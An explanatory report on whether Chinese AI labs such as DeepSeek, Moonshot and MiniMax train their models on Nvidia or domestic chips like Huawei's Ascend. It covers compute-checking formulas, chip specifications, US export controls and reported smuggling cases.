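# What Chinese AI labs train their frontier models on: Nvidia, domestic and mixed hardware

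## Training, inference, the chips involved, and how a hardware claim is checked

China's leading AI developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Zhipu, build large language models that compete with American ones, and have mostly used accelerators (processors built for AI arithmetic) from the American company Nvidia. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which accelerators Nvidia may sell to China, and Beijing has urged Chinese companies to buy from Chinese designers instead, especially Huawei, whose accelerators are called Ascend. The choice of hardware is therefore political as well as technical, which influences whether companies advertise what they use, deny it or keep quiet about it.

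In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western chips. In *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (17 June 2026), Shen reported that Chinese labs now widely ran their finished models on domestic chips, but that there was still no known case of a top Chinese model pretrained on them. Whether that is still true in December 2026 depends a good deal on what counts as "pretrained" and "known".

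### What "trained on Ascend" can mean

A language model starts as a huge set of parameters, adjustable numbers with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens (fragments of words) through the model. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Pretraining is usually by far the largest computation in the project. Thousands of chips work on the same step and have to exchange results before any can continue, so one slow or broken chip delays the rest.

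Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers, or has it attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed (reinforcement learning). Post-training normally takes much less computing than pretraining, though the share varies by lab.

Inference is running the finished model for users, with its parameters fixed. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt at once, and in the decode phase it produces the answer token by token. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a Huawei "supernode", a machine that joins 384 accelerators by very fast links. The paper notes that arithmetic speed mostly limits training, while decoding is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. A chip can therefore be good at training and poor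 at decoding, or the reverse.

When a lab announces that a model was "trained on Ascend", the natural reading is that all of its pretraining ran on Huawei chips, but the phrase is also literally true if the lab pretrained the model on Nvidia chips and used Ascend only for fine-tuning. The claim can also refer to a smaller model from the same family, with a few billion parameters, even though the headline applies it to the whole family. Sometimes no training ran on Ascend. Engineers rewrote a finished model's routines from CUDA (Nvidia's programming platform) to CANN (Huawei's counterpart) and announced that the model "supports" Ascend, which is a statement about inference.

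Announcements can be hard to place on this scale. For example, TechNode's *Alibaba's T-Head unveils self-developed AI chip Zhenwu 810E* (2026) describes an accelerator from Alibaba's chip unit as "deeply optimised for the training and inference" of Alibaba's Qwen models, and mentions clusters of 10,000 cards (the Chinese industry usually counts accelerators in "cards"). This wording doesn't establish whether Alibaba pretrained any particular Qwen model on those cards.

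### Two formulas for checking a training run

Most of the models discussed here use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Many of their layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. For example, Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, of which the router picks eight, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*. The model uses only 39 billion parameters, about 5% of the total, to process each token. The number of these active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires, while the total number determines how much memory the model needs.

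That gives the first formula, a standard approximation:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens*

The 6 comes from counting operations. When a token passes forward through the model, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, because at each layer the program calculates both how the error depends on the layer's inputs and how it depends on the layer's parameters. That adds 4. The approximation leaves out some of the attention mechanism's work, which grows with the length of the text, but it's good enough to catch large errors.

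Training a model with 39 billion active parameters on, say, 10 trillion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training a smaller model from the same family, with 3 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²², about 1/130 as many. Training the smaller model on domestic chips is an accomplishment, but it is very weak evidence that the same lab could have trained the larger one on them.

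The second formula is for model FLOPs utilization, or MFU:

*MFU = useful model arithmetic per second ÷ (number of chips × peak arithmetic per chip)*

"Useful" operations are those the first formula counts, so repeating a calculation to save memory doesn't add to the total. No training run gets near 100% of the theoretical peak. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which Nvidia's H100 reached only 70–75% of that peak on plain matrix multiplication, the operation that suits it best. Real runs lose more to communication. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing hardware, arithmetic units increasingly sit idle waiting for data when a run uses tens of thousands of chips. Large training runs tend to reach about 30–50%, and MoE models often less.

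Together, the two make a claim checkable. Training the same 39-billion-active model on 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C cards, each with a peak of about 750 trillion operations per second, would take about 12 days at an MFU of 30%. If a lab reports the model size, the number of tokens, the number of chips and the training time, a reader can calculate the MFU. An MFU of 90% would mean that at least one of the other numbers is wrong or doesn't mean what it seems to.

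This check can easily go wrong in two ways. First, "chip" can mean a card or a die. A 910C card holds two dies (separate pieces of silicon), so if "10,000 chips" meant 10,000 dies, the same run would take 24 days. Second, a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit ones, so a lab that trains in 8-bit format but divides by the 16-bit peak doubles its apparent efficiency.

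### The chips

An Ascend processor divides its work between "cube" units, which multiply matrices, and "vector" units, which handle nearly everything else, such as element-by-element addition. The cube units provide most of the chip's speed. On the 910 generation, the two kinds of unit have separate memories. They can exchange data only through the chip's shared cache and main memory, as *AMLA* (2025) describes, so programmers have to plan these transfers.

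The table gives peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic in trillions of operations per second (TFLOPS). Link speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with neighboring chips. Dashes mark figures too poorly sourced to print, including every figure for Baidu's Kunlun P800.

| Chip | Arithmetic (TFLOPS, 16-bit) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Standing of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
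| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 40 or 80 | 2.0 (80 GB version) | 600 | official |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 | official |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | official |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | official |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 280–400 | 64 (one version 32) | 1.6 (one version 0.8) | 392 | researchers' compilation, mostly from Huawei documents |
| Huawei Ascend 910C, **per card** | 752–781 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | arithmetic partly derived; rest from papers and trade press |
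| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 425–486 | 112–128 | 1.4–1.6 | up to 2,016 | official, two versions |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 425–547 | 96–144 | 4.0 | 1,680–2,016 | official, several versions |
| Baidu Kunlun P800 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Zhenwu 810E | about 200 | 96 | – | 700 | arithmetic estimated; rest official |
| Alibaba Zhenwu M890 | 600 | 144 | – | 800 | arithmetic from trade press; rest official |

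Nvidia made the H800 and the H20 for China, to fit under successive versions of the export rules. The H800 is an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s and its 16-bit arithmetic intact. The H20 is nearly the reverse, with fast memory and fast links but less than a sixth of the arithmetic. The H200 is the H100 with more and faster memory. (Press figures drift a little: TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 950 vs Nvidia H200 vs AMD MI300 Instinct* has 4.89 TB/s for it, against Nvidia's 4.8.)

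Dividing a chip's arithmetic speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) puts this at about 153 for the A100 and 295 for the H100. The H20's figure is 37 by the same calculation, which is why it is awkward for pretraining but good for decoding. Huawei has built a similar split into its 950 generation. The PR version has slower memory, for prefill and recommendation systems, and the DT version has faster memory, for decoding and training.

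The Ascend figures need more care because one name covers several products. CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, found at least four versions of the 910B in Huawei's documents. It calculates peak performance as 8,704 operations per core per clock cycle, times the number of cores, times the clock speed. For 24 cores at 1.8 GHz, this gives 376 TFLOPS, which matches the single figure Blablová and Rahman give for the 910B. Doubling it gives 752, their figure for the 910C. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists a 20-core 910B at 294.9 TFLOPS, while CSET lists a 20-core version at 313. Both figures appear to be right, as the paper seems to count only the cube units, and CSET the cube and vector units together.

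Figures for the 910C are given both per die and per card. Xue and colleagues give 378.9 TFLOPS, 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s, which they label as per die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s and 784 GB/s, evidently for the card. Huawei's own usage is also inconsistent. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a keynote by one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gives 384 "chips" and up to 300,000 TFLOPS for a supernode, or up to 781 TFLOPS per chip, so "chip" there means a card. But Huawei's *A200T A3 Box8 SuperPoD/Atlas 800I A3 SuperPoD/Atlas 800T A3 SuperPoD*, a page of software documentation, lists 16 "processors" in a server with eight two-processor modules. A chip count taken from the scheduling software will therefore be twice the count in purchasing records.

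The published specifications for the 950 also vary. Xu announced the DT version with 144 GB of memory, but Huawei now sells a 64-chip cabinet with 96 GB and 486 TFLOPS per chip, and an eight-chip 950DT server that works out to 425 TFLOPS per chip. Lockwood's *Ascend 910* summarizes a Huawei white paper that lists 547 TFLOPS for the top version. Huawei had planned the PR version for the first quarter of 2026 and the DT for the last. The 950s have a lower 16-bit peak than the 910C, but they natively support the 8-bit floating-point format FP8, which the 910C does not.

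Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has published memory and link speeds for its Zhenwu line, but reliable figures for arithmetic speed are scarce. Peddie, in *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative*, gives 600 TFLOPS for the M890 of May 2026, and Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* says the M890 has three times the performance of the 810E. If "performance" means 16-bit arithmetic, the 810E reaches about 200 TFLOPS, though this estimate depends on a single trade-press figure. It would be consistent with Caixin Global's *Alibaba's New Processor Shows Applications Are Key to AI Chip Success* (2026), which places the 810E between the H20 and the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links.

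In this debate, a chip counts as "domestic" if its designer is in China, even if it was made elsewhere. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. A model could therefore be "trained entirely on domestic chips" in the usual sense and still depend on foreign manufacturing.

### Grades of evidence

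The best evidence a lab can offer is a technical report that gives the type and number of chips, the token count, the running time and the measured throughput. These numbers constrain one another, so a reader can check them, and someone inventing results would have to make many such calculations agree. For example, the CloudMatrix384 paper gives the speed of DeepSeek's R1 model on a 910C both in tokens per second and in tokens per second per TFLOPS of peak. Dividing the first by the second gives a peak of about 1,504 TFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, and therefore 752 with 16-bit numbers, which agrees with the figure in the table.

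Still, such a report is the developer's own account, and outsiders rarely see the cluster. It can omit failed attempts or an earlier stage on other hardware. The developer gains scientific credit from it, and if a chip maker helped write it, the report is also sales material. In the CloudMatrix384 paper, a 910C processes prompts more slowly than an H100 in the default setup, at 5,655 tokens per second against 6,288. Per TFLOPS of peak compute, the 910C is more efficient, at 3.76 tokens per second against 3.18. The paper's introduction also gives the raw speeds, but it bases its comparison with Nvidia systems on that kind of efficiency. Both comparisons are correct, but dividing by peak compute favors the chip with the lower peak, and a lab training a model mostly cares about raw speed.

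A bare company statement ("we trained this model entirely on domestic computing power") is weaker evidence because it gives no figures to check. It does put the company's name to a claim, and listed companies in particular run some risk if they lie. But it usually leaves out the stage of training, the size of the model and the make of the chip. In January 2024, for example, the speech and AI company iFlytek was reported to have trained its Spark 3.5 model entirely on domestic hardware, the first such report about a Chinese language model, according to Blablová and Rahman. Even a reader who accepts the claim can't tell how hard the training was without a token count or a cluster size. Companies have plenty to gain from such statements, including state customers, goodwill in Beijing and appeal to investors. They can also have reasons to say nothing. Blablová and Rahman point out that companies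 using Huawei's chips risk American sanctions, and a lab with Nvidia chips of doubtful origin has an obvious motive for silence too. A missing hardware section is therefore not good evidence that a lab used either.

Chip vendors know how many chips they shipped and to whom, so they are decent sources on supply, but they are much less reliable on what customers did with the chips. They also have a commercial interest in what they report. Xu said Huawei's plan for making money from AI "is focused on hardware", so every model trained on Ascend advertises the product. *T-Head Unveils Specs of Its AI Chip* (Chen, 2026) reported that T-Head published the 810E's specifications amid rumors that it was preparing to go public. Even official specifications are worth checking. CSET found that the top 910B's peak was 80 TFLOPS above the original 910's, and that a quarter of the gain came from Huawei starting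 to count the vector units.

Government statements belong at about the same level. An American official may have intelligence on a lab's chips that no journalist can get, but the public sees only the conclusion, and officials on both sides have policies to defend. An accusation of smuggling supports the case for tighter export controls, and a domestic training success helps justify Beijing's spending on chips. These motives don't make a statement false, but it deserves little weight without evidence that others can examine.

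Anonymous sources in the press are often the only way to learn facts that the people involved want to hide, such as a failed training run or a shipment of banned chips. A good newspaper will have checked that the source was in a position to know, but readers can't check this themselves, and the source may be a rival's employee, a disappointed supplier or someone repeating office gossip about a different model. Matching reports from several outlets add support only if the outlets had different sources. Such reporting is still much stronger evidence than rumor. In 2025, for example, social-media users claimed that DeepSeek was training its next model, R2, on Ascend 910Bs, and Blablová and Rahman noted that nobody had confirmed it.

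The remaining method is to infer the hardware from clues such as number formats, published code, job advertisements, chip orders and release dates. These clues are much better for ruling out a chip than for establishing that a lab used it. The 910C handles 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers but has no native FP8, so a lab that described native FP8 pretraining in 2025 almost certainly didn't do it on that chip. This clue is much weaker now that the 950, which supports FP8, is on the market. Dates can also rule out a chip, since a lab can't have pretrained a spring 2026 model on a chip first shipped that autumn. But Ascend code in a model's public repository shows only that somebody has prepared the model to run on Ascend. Analysts who make these inferences gain attention from striking conclusions, and some sell research to investors, so it matters whether they publish their steps.

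## Labs that train on Nvidia chips and how they obtain them

Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, trained Kimi K2 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s, eight to a server, according to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which roughly 32 billion are active for each token, and Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The description of the cluster omits the number of chips and the running time, so readers can't calculate the MFU. The scale is still plausible, because 2,048 H800s, the number DeepSeek used for V3, would need about eight weeks at an MFU of 30%.

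Other details in the report also fit the H800. Moonshot spread each copy of the model over 256 chips, and parameters and related training data took up about 30 GB on each. The rest of an 80 GB card couldn't hold all the intermediate results, so the engineers recalculated some, compressed others to an 8-bit format and moved the remainder to the servers' ordinary memory. They didn't use 8-bit numbers for the arithmetic because early trials suggested this might make the model worse.

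Moonshot then extended K2 to images. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), again lists H800 clusters as the training hardware, according to a passage quoted on Lockwood's reference page *Kimi K2.5*.

It is harder to establish which chips trained K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Kimi's launch post describes a test of how well K3 could speed up low-level code, run on chips from an unnamed vendor and from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800, H20 and H200. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态* (吕, 2026), an article for the business outlet Yicai, identifies the Nvidia chip in that test as an H200 and mentions an H20 and an L20, also in speed tests. These tests don't show which chips trained K3.

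Meituan, best known for food delivery, reported in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that it pretrained a 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days. The introduction mentions training on "tens of thousands of accelerators" without naming their maker. It names Nvidia's H800 for inference, at over 100 tokens per second, which readers could easily mistake for a statement about training.

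The published numbers allow a rough check. With an average of 27 billion active parameters, the run took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 1.25 × 10¹⁸ per second for 30 days. About 4,200 H800s could do that at an MFU of 30%. If Meituan really used 20,000 accelerators for the run, each delivered only about 62 TFLOPS. That is 6% of an H800's peak, 20% of an A100's, 42% of an H20's and around 16–22% of an Ascend 910B's. So either the chips were slower than the H800, or the utilization was very poor, or "tens of thousands" describes a larger cluster than the one that did the pretraining. The check can't choose between an A100, an H20 and an Ascend, and LongCat-Flash shouldn't count as a documented Nvidia-trained model. (Meituan later said it trained its successor, LongCat-2.0, on domestic chips.)

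There is less evidence about the training hardware used by Tencent, which makes the Hunyuan models, and the start-up StepFun. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models, which suggests a stock of Nvidia chips but doesn't connect them to any one model. StepFun's 2025 paper on its Step-3 model reports decoding speed on Hopper chips and compares decoding costs on several Nvidia and Ascend chips, but these figures are about serving the model, not training it.

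### MiniMax M4

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, published unusually specific figures in 2025. Its paper on MiniMax-01 describes a training cluster that varied between 1,500 and 2,500 H800s. Its paper on M1, a reasoning model, reports that reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, which cost about $535,000 to rent. The implied price of a little over $2 per chip per hour is believable.

MiniMax was vaguer about M4, released on 3 December 2026 with 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. News reports described the model as adapted for Chinese chips. MiniMax's launch post names Huawei's Ascend 950DT and T-Head's Zhenwu M890 in a passage about decoding, the stage when a model writes its answer. During decoding, the model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens, and with long texts these fill the chip's fast memory. MiniMax redesigned the attention mechanism to store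 a quarter as much per token and moved most of the rest to solid-state drives, so that M4 could run well on chips with little memory.

This work also mattered for training because reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts at each kind of task. Generating those attempts is inference, even though it happens during post-training. MiniMax says it spent the equivalent of 20% of M4's pretraining compute on reinforcement learning, and that cheap decoding on domestic chips made this scale possible. 凤凰网's *闫俊杰复盘MiniMax一年* (2026) likewise describes the work on domestic chips as inference deployment that let MiniMax expand reinforcement learning. "Adapted for Chinese chips" therefore refers to inference, including inference during post-training.

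MiniMax writes in its launch post that it "hit the power wall on multiple chip platforms" in pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, presumably meaning that it ran the chips as hard as their power supply allowed. This could mean that some pretraining ran on domestic chips, but it could equally refer to two kinds of Nvidia chip. The 950DT probably wasn't used for pretraining, because Huawei had scheduled it for the last quarter of 2026 and the model came out in early December. The M890 dates from May, early enough that it could have been used.

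MiniMax also claims that M4 on the 950DT has three times the throughput of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, which has about eight times the 950DT's computing power. The models differ as well as the chips, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the two chips would perform with the same model.

*China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, gave M4 50 points out of 100 at a company event on 6 December and named limited computing power as the biggest constraint in building it. He also said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months, but he did not define efficiency, so the figure cannot be checked. A Huawei inference specialist spoke at the same event about connecting Ascend chips to vLLM, a popular program for serving models.

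### The rules since October 2022

The H800 appears in many reports because it was the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of 2023. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes American controls as expanding "in fits and starts" since 2022. Beijing began adding its own restrictions in 2025.

| Date | Measure | Effect on supply |
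|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licenses for chips above set limits on arithmetic and link speed | Stops ordinary sales of the A100 and H100. Nvidia makes the A800 and H800 with slower links |
| October 2023 | US drops the link-speed test and tightens the limits on arithmetic | Stops sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia designs the H20 |
| January–May 2025 | US issues the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, then announces that it won't enforce it | No licensing system for most other countries |
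| April 2025 | US requires a license for the H20 | Stops H20 sales |
| July–August 2025 | US agrees to license the H20 again, in return for 15% of the revenue | Reopens H20 sales on the American side |
| July–September 2025 | China's internet regulator questions Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20. Officials reportedly urge companies to avoid it, then tell them to stop ordering another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D | Discourages purchases that Washington now permits |
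| December 2025–January 2026 | US allows H200 sales to approved customers, in return for 25% of the revenue | Opens a route to a chip with the H100's full arithmetic |
| January 2026 | Chinese customs reportedly block the H200. Beijing then reportedly approves a first batch for a few large companies | Leaves each purchase to Beijing's discretion |
| May 2026 | US memo reaffirms the ban on selling Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, to Chinese companies | Confirms the limit on legal sales |
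| 19 November 2026 | US requires licenses for chips in foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Restricts rental abroad |

### Stockpiles and legal sales

The controls apply to exports, so a company that bought H800s before October 2023 can keep using them. Labs with these chips have the least reason to hide their hardware when they publish their methods, which probably explains why Moonshot and MiniMax named the H800. The published record may therefore be biased toward older hardware.

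Larger models take longer to train on a fixed stockpile of chips. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2, so it needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token. Even with no more training data than K2, K3 would have taken about six months to train on 2,048 H800s at an MFU of 30%.

The H20 was a weak replacement for the H800 in pretraining. Matching one H800's peak arithmetic speed takes about 6.7 H20s, so replacing 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700. The H20 was more useful for decoding, including during reinforcement learning. Sales were substantial until Washington stopped them, and Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in April 2025. For the quarter that ended in October 2025, after Washington had allowed sales again, Nvidia reported about $50 million. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said large orders had not come because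 of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Beijing's discouragement therefore seems to have been effective, though companies might also have hesitated to build on a chip that Washington had already cut off once.

The H200 would be far more useful for pretraining, but sales need permission from both the US and Chinese governments. The approvals Reuters reported in January 2026 don't show how many chips arrived or how the buyers used them.

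### Renting clusters abroad

A Chinese lab can also use Nvidia chips remotely, in data centers outside China. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent had gained access to a large share of about 15,000 Blackwell chips run by the Japanese company Datasection. American law required a license to ship such chips to a Chinese company's own data center abroad, but generally didn't stop a foreign owner from renting them to a Chinese company.

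The US Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026. Its announcement, Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule was written at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. (The government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

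The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that the exporter knows will supply a "significant volume" of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a data center takes on such customers later. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centers that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

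Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at a total processing performance of 12,000,000, added up across a data center or several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100's is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to roughly 760 H100s. Even if the chips in the Tencent report were no faster than H100s, they would total about 20 times the threshold. But 760 H100s at an MFU of 30% could pretrain K2 in about five months. The rule therefore makes frontier training abroad much harder but still allows enough computing power for smaller models, fine-tuning and experiments.

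The law firm calls some of the government's claims about earlier rental arrangements "contestable". The rule seems to have had an immediate commercial effect. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training back to China and run more of their inference abroad.

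### Alleged smuggling

Court records confirm that restricted chips have reached China illegally, in modest numbers. In a Texas case that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025, a company and its owner pleaded guilty over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 5,300 chips. A month earlier, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that allegedly sent 400 A100s to China. Neither case connects the chips to a particular model.

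SemiAnalysis believes far more chips have been smuggled than prosecutors have identified. AIAIAI.FYI reports the firm's estimate as more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. At 1.5 gigawatts, that would be 750,000 to a million chips, assuming each draws 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis for "hundreds of thousands" of smuggled chips. The true number is uncertain, but prosecutors have plainly caught only part of the trade.

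The best-known accusation is about Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that, if the account is right, Moonshot got around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. There is a similar allegation about DeepSeek's V4.

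Kratsios may have had intelligence reports to rely on, but he said only that the chips were "likely" used to train the model. The accusation also combines two different acts. Buying the servers for use in China without a license would break a long-standing rule. The rental of chips in Thailand came months before the Commerce Department wrote a rule specifically about remote access, and its legality would depend on who owned the data center and how the chips got there.

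According to Stan, documents that Bloomberg obtained in November 2026 describe an August agreement for Moonshot to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China, for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350% above the American rate. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that presents itself as a DJI drone distributor, had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcohol. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained an export license.

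Even if the documents are genuine, they can't show how Moonshot trained K3, because the model came out in July, before the agreement. At the usual eight chips each, the servers would also hold only 256 B300s, which is enough for experiments, post-training or serving, but a very small cluster for pretraining a model of K3's size.

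## DeepSeek V3 and R1 on Nvidia, and the reported attempt to train R2 on Ascend

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, has published detailed figures for the Nvidia chips it used to train V3 and R1. All public information about its reported attempt to train a successor, R2, on Huawei's chips comes from anonymous sources, and most of it from one newspaper article.

### The documented runs

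V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs. This took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour), or about 54 days on the whole cluster.

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, by using reinforcement learning to teach the already pretrained V3 to work through problems at length. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training used 512 H800s, for about 198 hours on R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and about 80 hours on R1 itself. DeepSeek had first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100s.

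| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

Pretraining V3 accounts for 91% of these GPU-hours. The R1 rows add up to $294,000. Many news reports gave this as the cost of R1, but it excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on. The table also omits earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek acknowledges for V3.

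### Working out V3's MFU

DeepSeek published every number that the two formulas for checking a training run require:

*training compute ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ operations*

*chip time = 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.59 × 10⁹ seconds*

*speed per chip ≈ 3.29 × 10²⁴ ÷ 9.59 × 10⁹ ≈ 343 TFLOPS*

*MFU ≈ 343 ÷ 989 ≈ 35%*

The 989 TFLOPS in the last line is the H800's peak with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek engineers published their own measurement a few months later. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, give 385 TFLOPS per chip, or 38.9% of the same peak. (They also give 43.7%, which comes from a convention that counts the attention between each token and the tokens after it, although the model doesn't use it.)

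Most of the gap between 35% and 38.9% comes from attention, which the first formula leaves out. The formula gives 222 billion operations per token, while Zhao and colleagues put the total at about 250 billion for texts of 4,096 tokens. With 250 billion, the calculation above gives 386 TFLOPS and an MFU of 39%, almost exactly what they measured.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek appears to have calculated the total by multiplying a measured speed by the number of tokens, rather than taking it from a log of the cluster's use. DeepSeek says each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, which for 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2,664,000. If so, the total would leave out time lost to crashes and restarts, and the real run could have taken somewhat longer than 54 days. DeepSeek does report that the run had no unrecoverable jumps in the error and that it never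 had to roll the model back to an earlier state.

The choice of peak matters more. V3 was the first very large open model pretrained mainly in FP8. The simple formula gives an MFU of only about 17% against the H800's 8-bit peak of about 1,980 TFLOPS. Neither this percentage nor the one based on the 16-bit peak is quite right, because DeepSeek did most matrix multiplications in 8-bit numbers but kept attention and several other sensitive parts at higher precision. A comparison of V3 with a 16-bit run on Ascend should include speed per chip as well as MFU.

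### Were they really H800s?

American rules have never allowed Nvidia to sell the H100 freely in China, so a lab that had used H100s would have good reason to write "H800" in its report. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises this possibility and mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. It also cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who pointed out that V3's design suits chips with slow links between them.

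The engineering papers support his account. One common way to train a large model is to split each layer's matrices across several chips, which then have to exchange results within every layer. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided this during training because of the H800's reduced link speed. With the H100's full-speed links, DeepSeek would have had much less reason to avoid it. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek used no H100s, but it would be odd to design a model around a limitation its chips didn't have.

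The number of chips DeepSeek owns is more disputed. High-Flyer began buying them long before the export controls. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, designed in 2021 and later used to train DeepSeek's language models. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many. A September 2025 Reuters story published by CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, reports that DeepSeek had just admitted for the first time that it owned A100s. However, An and colleagues, who list DeepSeek as their employer, had described them a year earlier.

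No such paper exists for the later chips. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, said High-Flyer and DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips in addition to the A100s: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s acquired after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

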